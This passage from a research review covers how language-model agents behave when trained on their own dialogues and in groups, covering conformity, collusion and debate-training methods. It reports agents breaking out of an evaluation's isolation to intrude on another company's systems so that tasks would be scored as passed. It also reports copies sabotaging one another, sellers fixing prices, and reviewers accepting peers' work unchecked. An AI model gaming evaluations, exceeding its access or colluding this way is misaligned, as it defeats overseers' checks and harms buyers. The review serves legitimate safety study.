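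The models learned much less about bargaining. In the mixed game with people, the correlation between training round and score fell from 0.29 to −0.04 once the researchers excluded games without a deal. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Among completed deals in the mixed game, the Pareto-optimal share rose from about 32% to 48% with training when copies of a model played each other, but with people it was 67% before training and 64% after.

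Dialogues in the mixed game became shorter and used fewer different words, whereas those in the cooperative game became longer and kept or expanded their vocabulary. Liao, Tomlin and Klein suggest that long arguments were more likely to go off track and end without a deal, which scored zero and kept the dialogue out of the training data. This could encourage premature agreement, since a copy that stops arguing sooner is more likely to produce a dialogue that is kept for training, though a quick deal isn't necessarily a bad one.

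The strictly competitive game is the most worrying case for training on consensus. Few of its games produced a positive score, so the researchers also kept games with a score of zero that ended in a valid deal. A dialogue could therefore be kept because it reached agreement, even if the player gained nothing. The models became better at making deals with copies of themselves, but even the best ones routinely failed to reach deals with people, and none improved against GPT-4.

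A smaller gap of this kind appeared in another experiment with the mixed game. The researchers first trained the model on negotiations written by GPT-4, then on its own dialogues. After the second round, it scored an average of 5.8 both with copies of itself and with people. After the third, its average fell to 3.6 with people but only to 5.6 with copies, so tests between copies would have missed most of the decline.

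### Training on self-talk

In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024), a model with 30 billion parameters played a client, and a different model with 7 billion played an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a doctor, who had to follow a set sequence of questions. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations, trained only the agent, and tested it in 100 new conversations.

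| Training data | Average steps completed | Conversations finished | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.15 | 26% | 0.69 |
| All conversations | 2.22 | 29% | 0.60 |
| Best 5% | 2.54 | 36% | 0.66 |
| Best 1% | 2.31 | 29% | 0.69 |

The diversity score measures how much the wording differs between conversations. It fell most when the researchers trained on all the data, so filtering for success did not cause the drop. The comparison is not quite fair, because the best 1% is only about 90 conversations, which may have been too few to change the model much. Human judges preferred the agent trained on the best 5% in most respects, and usually thought that training on all the data had made the agent worse.

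Some loss of variety is desirable here, since an agent that follows the required questions will sound more uniform. But one trained agent returned to its opening question after a good start and got stuck in a loop with the client. In preliminary tests with several rounds of training, Ulmer and colleagues saw small gains at first, but the process became unstable when too few conversations passed the filter.

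### Repetition without training

Models can fall into repetitive conversation without training on their own dialogues, so a loop in a trained model's conversation does not prove that training caused it. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, respond to each other 25 times without further training. Each model saw only the other's latest output, with no instructions. Of the 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. In one, an opening sentence about train stations led to a long list of local places the speaker liked to visit, and both models then kept producing that list.

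The two models had different weights and training data, so repetition can occur even when models are not copies of each other. But the setup made repetition likely because base models tend to repeat earlier text. The models also had no problem to solve and could not see earlier messages that might have brought them back to the topic. The 70% rate doesn't apply to debaters because they have a question to answer.

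*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from what happens when a fixed model repeatedly processes its own output. The text then changes but the weights do not, and the variety of sentences can even increase. Starting a new conversation removes any repetition that has built up, but if the repetitive conversation becomes training data, the next model may learn to repeat itself.

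### Rare text and minority answers

Dissent in a debate is like rare text because few copies of the model produce it. Rare text disappears in model collapse partly by chance, but training on consensus removes minority answers by design. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy independently gives the less common one 5% of the time. If the next model trained on all the responses, that answer's expected share would still be 5%. If it trained only on responses that matched the majority of three copies, the share would fall to about 0.5%, because the answer would be kept only when at least two copies gave it. Another round would reduce it to about 0.005%.

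Collecting more responses protects against loss by chance, but it makes this kind of selection harsher.

What counts as harm also differs. In research on model collapse, the model is meant to reproduce the original data, so any lost content is an error. In the debates of Samanta and colleagues, most dissenting answers were wrong, and a good training method should make such answers rarer. Falling diversity therefore does not show that training on debates has damaged the model. A better test is whether the model still finds the right answer at least once in many attempts. Ye and colleagues used this test to detect a loss that did not show up in average accuracy.

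Accumulating data would help only if the archive included dissenting responses. If the responses had already passed a consensus filter, the archive would preserve the early majority answers, whether right or wrong. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtered data for future work, so their bound does not cover this case. Even with a complete archive, DPO would train the model against the dissenting responses.

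Mixing in correct data may also help less in vote-based training than in ordinary training on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues nearly prevented the decline in ordinary training by keeping 10% of the original data. Vote-based training still collapsed when Wang, Lu and colleagues supplied correct answers to a random 20% of the questions. The settings differ in many ways, but a plausible reason is that the votes kept rewarding wrong answers, which ordinary training does not do.

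## Evidence on collusion and spontaneous coordination

Suppose three copies of a model all answer 15 to 7 + 8 − 3. If each independently left out the subtraction, they agree because they are alike. If they are rewarded for matching and have settled on 15 because it is easy to match, they are coordinating, which is what the task asks for if they only have to match. This coordination is collusion only if their task is to find the right answer, because they are then collecting the reward while defeating its purpose.

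The clearest public case is an incident from July 2026. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, even though the evaluation was meant to isolate them from each other. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were trying to get impossible tasks scored as passed.

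A single incident can't show whether training on dialogues makes collusion more likely, and most experiments can't either, because they only prompt finished models. Researchers changed a model's weights in only three of the studies below, training sellers in a simulated market, a planner paired with a worker, and agents that review each other's work.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of a model often make the same choice without arranging it. In a prompting-only experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

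Acting alike can also leave every copy worse off. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but can gain at each other's expense by defecting, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests instead of taking turns, as colluding agents would have. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

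Copies of a model also do not automatically side with each other when their instructions conflict, even though their weights are identical. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

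### Following the majority without a reward

Agents can also coordinate when nothing rewards them for it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. The prompt included no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

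The researchers also swapped the names of the two opinions at random between steps, so a shared liking for one letter could not produce the consensus. What remains is conformity, which they describe with the formula

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1].

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody holds it to 1 when everyone does. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The formula is nearly the same as Okawa's, and here too a small majority tends to grow only if β is above 1.

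Unanimity requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most models β falls as the group grows, so unanimity becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit was above 1,000, the largest size they examined. The time that 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo took to agree comes from a single simulation.

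It is unclear why the limit exists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and attributes the limit to perception, because agents always followed a 75–25 majority but had more trouble recognizing a narrow one in a longer list. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major difference in how well models counted items in lists of different lengths, and attribute the effect to the social setting of the prompt. The answer matters little for debates, because groups of three to ten copies are far below even Llama's limit.

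Okawa suppressed consensus by raising the sampling temperature, but De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change in P(m) between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Much of the variation in their experiment may have come from the order and random names in each list rather than from sampling. If so, raising the temperature would not reliably keep copies from converging.

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports another result from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could turn a whole group toward an opinion its members had been trained to avoid, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed those agents.

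### Rewards for matching a partner

In the naming game, agents earn a reward for agreeing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeatedly paired copies of a model at random and had each choose one of two words. Each copy gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. It could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

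To study large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and five encounters there are only 1,365 histories, so they could simulate thousands of copies of a model without running it again.

The group's choice could differ from its members' initial preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification:** a slight individual preference became a near-certain group choice.
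- **Creation:** copies with no initial preference reliably settled on one word. For one such pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose the same word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew.
- **Reversal:** the group settled on the word that its members had initially disfavored. Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when it had no history to go on, but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

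In a small group, chance determines which word wins, because a word that gets ahead early quickly fills every copy's memory. In a large group, chance averages out, and the outcome depends on a small bias in how copies respond to mixed histories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The agents followed the incentives in their payoffs, so this is not collusion. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for the gap between individual and group preferences, not for a conflict with human values. But because of reversal, testing each copy on its own would miss a shared error that becomes popular only once the copies respond to each other. It is unknown how often this happens on questions with a right answer, since a correct argument could bring the group back to that answer.

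### When agreement conflicts with finding the truth

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyze what happens when debaters' incentives differ from the purpose of the debate. The paper, which they revised for the ICML conference in 2026, considers two debaters and a judge, and compares three goals:

- **Competition:** each debater tries to make the judge choose its side.
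- **Consensus:** both debaters try to end up agreeing.
- **Collaboration:** each debater tries to give the judge as much new information about the right answer as possible.

The judge starts with some odds that an answer is right and, for each message, multiplies them by a factor that reflects the strength of its evidence. Suppose the odds start even. One debater's mistaken argument halves them, and the other's sound objection multiplies them by six, leaving odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the right answer. If the second debater withdraws its objection for the sake of agreement, the judge sees only the mistaken argument, and the odds are 2 to 1 against the right answer. Seeking consensus does harm here without anyone making a false statement, because it removes informative disagreement.

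Competition has a different flaw in that it rewards debaters for the verdict and not for the truth, so they gain from misleading messages whenever those persuade the judge. A perfectly rational judge would learn to ignore messages that carry no information, and would then decide no better than without a debate, but a real judge can do worse by believing them.

Chen and colleagues prove that the judge's risk of error is lowest with collaboration and highest with competition. This ranking depends partly on their definitions. They evaluate competition by its worst equilibrium (a situation in which neither debater gains by changing only its own messages), but consensus and collaboration by their best. They also define collaborative debaters as valuing information about the truth, and prompting a model to value it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

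To test the idea, they wrote prompts for a collaborative protocol called ColMAD. Debaters supply evidence that the other side has missed, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A script checks their quotations word for word. The task was to find errors in GPT-4's responses, and the score (F2) gives more weight to missed errors than to false alarms. The results are averages over ten runs, with the first debater in each pair also acting as the judge:

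| F2 score | Better debater alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration scored 12 to 37 points higher than competition but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus, and in one pair it did worse than the better debater alone. The transcripts fit the analysis better than the scores do. Competing debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case. Consensus-seeking debaters repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, and when they disagreed, which side prevailed had little to do with which was right.

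The experiment can't show that the change of goal caused the improvement, because ColMAD also adds quotation checks and self-review. Each pair consisted of two different models, and Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the models' different knowledge. Copies of one model have less information to exchange, so they may gain less from the same protocol.

### Information that only one agent has

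Copies can still learn from each other if each receives different facts. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four agents had favored the worse option, while facts that only one agent had showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, but in groups of the other models this happened in only 17% to 36%. Four agents choosing at random would reach such a majority 31% of the time. Since the models could solve the problem alone, the failure arose in the discussion, where agents either did not volunteer their private facts or did not press them once a consensus had formed. No agent gained from the wrong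 choice, so this is premature agreement rather than collusion.

Telling agents to trust each other more would be a risky remedy. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent make decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can get better at deciding when to trust.

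### Price-fixing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market as sellers with the same wholesale price and told each to maximize its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

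The agents served the goal in their instructions, profit, at the expense of the competition that protects buyers. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether it is judged by that goal or by the buyers' interests. Matching prices are also weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because copies of a model might arrive at the same price independently. Anthropic doesn't report how the sellers responded when one of them undercut the rest.

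In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) set out to measure that response. In economics, a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating, since each can otherwise gain by undercutting the others. Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that enforces the high price will also cut its price there while staying at 1.81 in the original.

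They trained small models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning against different partners, and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Typical runs looked like this, with prices and profits scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level:

| Training partner | Price | Profit | Share of a 10% cut that the rival matched | Effect on the seller that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
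| Its own copies | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0% | Unclear |
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0% | Gained |
| A rival that often undercut it | 1.16 | 0.96 | 100% | Lost |

The last two rows have almost the same prices and profits, but the copies enforced the high price only in the last. The model had learned to match its rival's price cuts, which happened to sustain a cartel when it played against a copy of itself. Enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No model learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred its rival from cheating.

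Training against copies did not teach models to punish cheating, because the copies never cheated systematically. It could still produce results like a cartel's. In a simulated trading market, self-play taught a model to order a quantity equal to the asset value shown in its prompt. In one version of the market, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. The model traded the same way when it was alone, so its copies were acting alike without coordinating.

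Talk of retaliation is a poor predictor of a model's behavior. Tran and Yu also tested nine prompted sellers, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, yet reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Some other models wrote about retaliating but never did.

Copies trained on consensus labels would not need to punish a copy for departing from the consensus, because it would lose its own reward by doing so. A seller in a cartel, by contrast, can earn more by undercutting the others. The models that learned to answer "1" to everything show that such agreement can be stable even without communication. Negotiation self-play provides similar evidence, since copies learned to close deals even in games where one player's gain was the other's loss. Tran and Yu's test could therefore find no enforcement among debaters that had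 reached a harmful consensus.

### Lazy agents

Sharing a reward can also lead one agent to stop contributing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the "lazy agent" problem, which researchers knew about before they trained language models in groups. Once one agent has learned something useful, training can discourage a second agent from exploring, because the second agent's attempts may disrupt the first agent's performance.

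Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in two agents that share weights. One agent plans the solution and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. After an existing training method rewarded both roles based only on the final answer, the second agent often left its turn blank or merely summarized what the planner had written.

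To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the planner dominated. Accuracy on 500 math problems barely moved:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After standard training | 74.4% |
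| After standard training, with a prompt discouraging trivial replies | 75.6% |
| After training with the researchers' corrections | 78.4% |

The drop after standard training amounts to three problems, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that one agent had stopped working.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a four-turn dialogue earn the same positive score, each turn of the shorter one receives twice the weight. Blank or trivial replies tend to produce shorter dialogues, so training favors them. They state that this bias also holds when both dialogues fail, but under their formula the larger weight would then discourage the shorter dialogue more strongly. The bias therefore depends on how often short dialogues succeed. Removing the division reduced the laziness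 but did not eliminate it, so the researchers also had to reward messages for influencing later steps.

A lazy agent's behavior closely resembles deference. In a debate where every copy gets the same reward for the group's answer, a copy that repeats its peer's solution gets as much as one that checks it. The lazy agent is not colluding, since it gains nothing at the expense of the task and the pair might do better if it contributed.

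### Approving work without checking it

An agent can even lose its reward by checking. In the game that Luo and colleagues study, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B each solve a task and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after reading its complete log. The logs are thousands of characters long, but the copies can send each other only about 1,000 characters, so the rule always requires them to reject. Each copy then learns whether its verdict matched the actual quality of the work.

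The work was correct about 87% of the time, so with 10 points for a matching verdict, accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points and following the rule earns 1.3. The copies never accepted in the first of ten episodes, but both accepted in 65% of episodes overall, with no change to their weights. In ten other configurations, including closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the rate ranged from 14% to 85%.

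The incentive to trust peers blindly grows as agents become more competent, because their peers are right more often. Suppose a matching verdict earns +1 and a mismatch −1, with an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Rejecting would be worthwhile only if that penalty exceeded 11 points at 87% accuracy, or 36 points at 95%.

Luo and colleagues call this collusion, and it does defeat the purpose of the review, but there is less evidence that the copies coordinate. When they paired an untrained copy with one trained to follow the rule, the untrained copy still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. Each copy seems to have learned from its own feedback that blind acceptance was rewarded, whether or not its partner did the same.

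*Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that agents kept colluding after the reward for it had stopped, even when they were told it had stopped, and that an agent continued after the researchers replaced its partner. The collusion ended when the researchers wiped the agents' memory or made the rule possible to follow. A short test that looks for collusion by changing the reward could therefore miss it. Collusion learned through training would be harder to undo, because wiping an agent's memory doesn't change the model's weights.

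Training can also remove the habit. Luo and colleagues rewarded each copy for solving its own task and separately scored its verdicts. Without the complete log, accepting earned −1 and rejecting earned 0, regardless of the quality of the work. With the log, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. After training on 192 six-episode games, the rate at which both copies accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% in ten-episode tests, while task success stayed about the same (87.0% before and 86.5% after).

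When the log could be sent and arrived complete, the trained copies accepted in 92.3% of cases, almost the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject. They also kept to the rule with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts. Unlike a consensus label, this reward relied on an answer key for the tasks and a script that checked whether the evidence had arrived.

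## Experiments that train models to correct each other

Most tests of conformity present only wrong peers, so a copy that never changes its answer passes them, even though it is useless in a debate because it never accepts a correction. Training counts as progress only if it makes copies better at resisting wrong peers without making them less receptive to right ones.

### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

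*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures both in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion weights, using scripted peers who all agreed. The researchers then repeated both tests with six prompts meant to reduce conformity, without changing any weights. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Prompt | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
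|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

When the results are plotted against each other, those for the first five prompts and for no prompt fall close to a downward-sloping line, which the paper calls a frontier. The same pattern appeared on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A prompt moves a model along the line, toward stubbornness or deference, but not above it.

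Reflection does best of the five on resistance, but it lowers receptivity by almost two points for each point of resistance it adds, so it helps only if peers are wrong in at least two-thirds of the disagreements. It barely changes the break-even point, which is how often peers must be right for a model's switching to do no net harm. The break-even point falls from about 30% to 28% on MMLU and gets slightly worse on GPQA, rising from about 46% to 48%.

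This is probably because a model facing bare assertions has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on, so it can't tell a confident peer that is right from one that is wrong. The researchers wrote Anchored Reconsideration to address this by asking the model to switch only for a reason it could name, but it had the same tradeoff as the others.

Reasoning before answering gives the model something besides its peers' answers to rely on. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as math and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, and lowered the break-even point from about 32% to 23%. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed resistance and receptivity by at most 1.3 points each. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but a rater who knew only the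 criterion sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. GPQA questions also allow derivations, but these models answered only 36.9% of them correctly, and a failed derivation does not protect a model from wrong peers.

If this account is right, training should teach copies to check answers for themselves instead of teaching them to be firmer or more open.

### Training on two conflicting solutions

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the method that Liu and colleagues built on their theory of private critique, comes closest to that. For each math question, it works as follows:

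1. The model writes eight solutions, and an answer key gives each a reward of +1 or −1. The method skips questions on which all eight are right or all are wrong.
2. A script selects two of the solutions. Random pairing takes any two, which may agree. Frequency-based pairing takes one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order.
3. The script presents one solution as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a peer's. The prompt asks the model to find the conflicts, identify the errors, and then switch or defend its answer.
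4. The model writes four or eight new solutions, which the answer key scores in the same way. The model trains on both sets.

Suppose six of the eight solutions to 7 + 8 − 3 give 15 and two give 12. Frequency-based pairing gives the model one of each, so it can't earn the reward by counting how often each answer appears or by relying on their order. Choosing the answer it usually gives could still work fairly well on other questions, but it fails here because 15 is wrong. Sometimes both solutions in a pair are wrong, so choosing either one fails.

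Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same dataset with the same kind of reward. The table shows the accuracy of five copies' vote, averaged over four math tests:

| Accuracy (%) | Before debate | After one round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, frequency-based pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
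| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, frequency-based pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, random pairs | 56.4 | 60.0 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, frequency-based pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Debate would not change the vote if the copies merely followed the majority, so the larger gains after debate suggest that the trained copies had become better at judging solutions. Extra computation doesn't explain the result, because the 4B model reached 55.8% after debate with only 125 training steps, compared with 52.9% after 200 steps of ordinary training.

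The individual switches support this. After ordinary training, 3.3% of the 4B copies' answers went from right to wrong during debate and 5.3% went from wrong to right. After training on frequency-based pairs, the figures were 2.2% and 9.4%. About half of the first answers were right, so the share of right answers lost fell from roughly 6% to 4%, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 11% to 20%. None of the five prompts on the frontier improved both rates. The measurements differ, though, because these peers were rarely unanimous and Liu and colleagues had no condition in which copies reconsidered alone.

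Even after this training, the 4B copies lost about a point on MATH-500 when they debated. In one case, four of five copies correctly simplified an expression to 2k + 2, while the fifth went on to answer 2, the coefficient of k, which the question had not asked for. After the debate, more copies gave the wrong answer. Before the debate, wrong responses in this setting averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long responses dominated what the copies read. The mistake spread from a minority, so a test that measures only deference to majorities would have missed it.

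### Credit for improving other agents' answers

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning rewards a copy only for its own answers. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, also reward it for what its answer does to others. They let several models debate and train them together. A verifier, which is a separate model, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. In a debate with two turns, the reward for an agent's first answer is

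[own score + γ · (average score of all agents in the next turn)] / (1 + γ),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later answers.

Suppose γ is 1 and the verifier gives 12 a score of 0.9 and 15 a score of 0.1. Copy A answers 12, while copies B and C answer 15. If A persuades them both, its first answer earns 0.9. If all three keep their answers, it earns 0.63, and if A switches to 15, it earns 0.5. B and C also gain by switching to 12, because their second answers then score 0.9 instead of 0.1. The method adds further incentives for corrective and persuasive discussion.

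Consensus labels would reward the opposite behavior in this example. But the reward is only as accurate as the verifier, which must be trained on questions with known answers. If the verifier scores 15 as correct, it rewards B and C for persuading A to abandon 12.

Park and colleagues argue that the agents have to learn together. In their simplified game, an agent can contribute partial ideas, which lowers its immediate chance of being right but can help the group later. An agent that trained against a fixed partner tended to avoid contributing, even when the partner contributed 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more. This result depends on the question needing contributions from both agents. If one agent's contribution is enough, an agent with a willing partner has a reason to do less, and training could produce lazy agents instead. Park and colleagues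 also report that training language models jointly improved their collaboration, including on kinds of tasks they had not trained on, whereas training them individually was not enough.

Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) also treat collaboration as something models have to learn. In *ACC-Collab*, they train a two-agent team, an actor and a critic, and report better results than earlier multi-agent methods on a wide range of benchmarks.

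### Rewards for stability and early agreement

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, take nearly the opposite approach. They noticed that agents in failed debates changed their answers more often and disagreed more than agents in successful ones. Their method, Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization, therefore pays for stability and agreement. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

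- **Stability:** 1 minus the rate at which agents change their answers between rounds.
- **Agreement:** 1 minus the average share of pairs of agents that disagree, counting every round from the first answers on.
- **Confidence:** 1 minus the average of three measures of uncertainty in the final round, namely how spread out the answers are, whether anyone dissents, and how often removing one agent would change the vote.
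- **Correctness:** 1 if the final majority matches the ground truth, and 0 otherwise.

The first three terms reward premature agreement as much as sound agreement. The table applies them to three copies that debate 7 + 8 − 3 for five rounds, assuming that every term has a weight of 1:

| Debate | Without correctness | With correctness |
|---|---|---|
| All answer 12 from the start | 3.00 | 4.00 |
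| All answer 15 from the start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A starts alone with 12 and gives in after one round | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| A starts alone with 12 and persuades the others after one round | 2.72 | 3.72 |
| Two answer 12 and one answers 15 throughout | At most 1.69 | At most 2.69 |

Without the correctness term, an agent earns more by giving in to two peers than by persuading them, because only one answer has to change instead of two. A group that answered "1" to every question would earn the maximum. Even with the correctness term, a group earns more when everyone agrees on a wrong answer than when the majority is right and one member keeps dissenting.

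Training raises the probability of debates whose reward is above the average in their batch. With equal weights, that average would start at about 3.0, judging by the accuracy and uncertainty that Tang and colleagues report for untrained agents on GSM8K. Training would then have little effect on a unanimous mistake at first, but would weaken it once accuracy improved. Without the correctness term, the average would start at about 2.3, and training would strengthen a unanimous mistake from the first update, exactly as much as a unanimous right answer.

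The least certain agents get more reward for stability and less for correctness. With the paper's default setting, the weight on correctness falls from 1 to 0.53 for an agent whose debates have a system-level uncertainty of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The least certain agents may also have the most mistakes to correct.

In the reported results, accuracy among five copies of Qwen-3-8B rose from 65.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 73.5% to 90.2% on CommonsenseQA. Mixed groups of five models improved by similar amounts and were also more robust when the researchers made some agents argue for subtle mistakes.

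Some of the gain on GSM8K may reflect a low starting score, since Srivastava and colleagues measured 90.7% for a smaller Qwen model answering alone. The comparison with the two other training methods is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues describe one of them as optimizing for consensus, so part of the advantage over it could come from the answer key. Removing any one of the first three terms lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 8 points in the mixed group, so these terms seem to help when combined with a reward for correctness. But no experiment removed the correctness term or used it alone.

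### When an answer key teaches conformity

Ground truth doesn't prevent a model from learning to defer. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, rewarded small models for correct answers after showing them two peers, one always right and one always wrong. They then tested the models with two wrong peers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained and tested alone | One peer right | Both peers wrong |
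|---|---|---|---|
| Math, peers' answers only | 64.9 | 73.0 | 5.4 |
| Math, answers and reasoning | 64.9 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| Programming, peers' answers only | 63.5 | 75.7 | 12.2 |
| Programming, answers and reasoning | 63.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 |

The model that trained alone solved almost two-thirds of the math problems. The one that trained with peers solved about one in twenty when both peers were wrong. One peer had always been right in training, so the model could earn the reward just by choosing between the two answers. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the untrained model did with two wrong peers, so some of this weakness may have existed before training. Still, the result is a reason to include training cases where every peer is wrong, as Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning does with some of its pairs.

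The models in this experiment also received a record of how each peer had answered five earlier questions, but mostly did not use it. Accuracy changed little when the researchers swapped the peers' roles so that the peer with the good record was wrong.

Epistemic Context Learning makes the model use these records by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the peers' past answers, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' current answers. The model earns a reward of 1 for naming the right peer in the first stage, and a reward for answering correctly in the second. With peers' reasoning included, this method raised accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both the math and programming tests.

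The separation is essential. When the model was given everything at once and could earn the extra reward for naming the reliable peer, its accuracy on answers-only math fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. It had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers without using the record.

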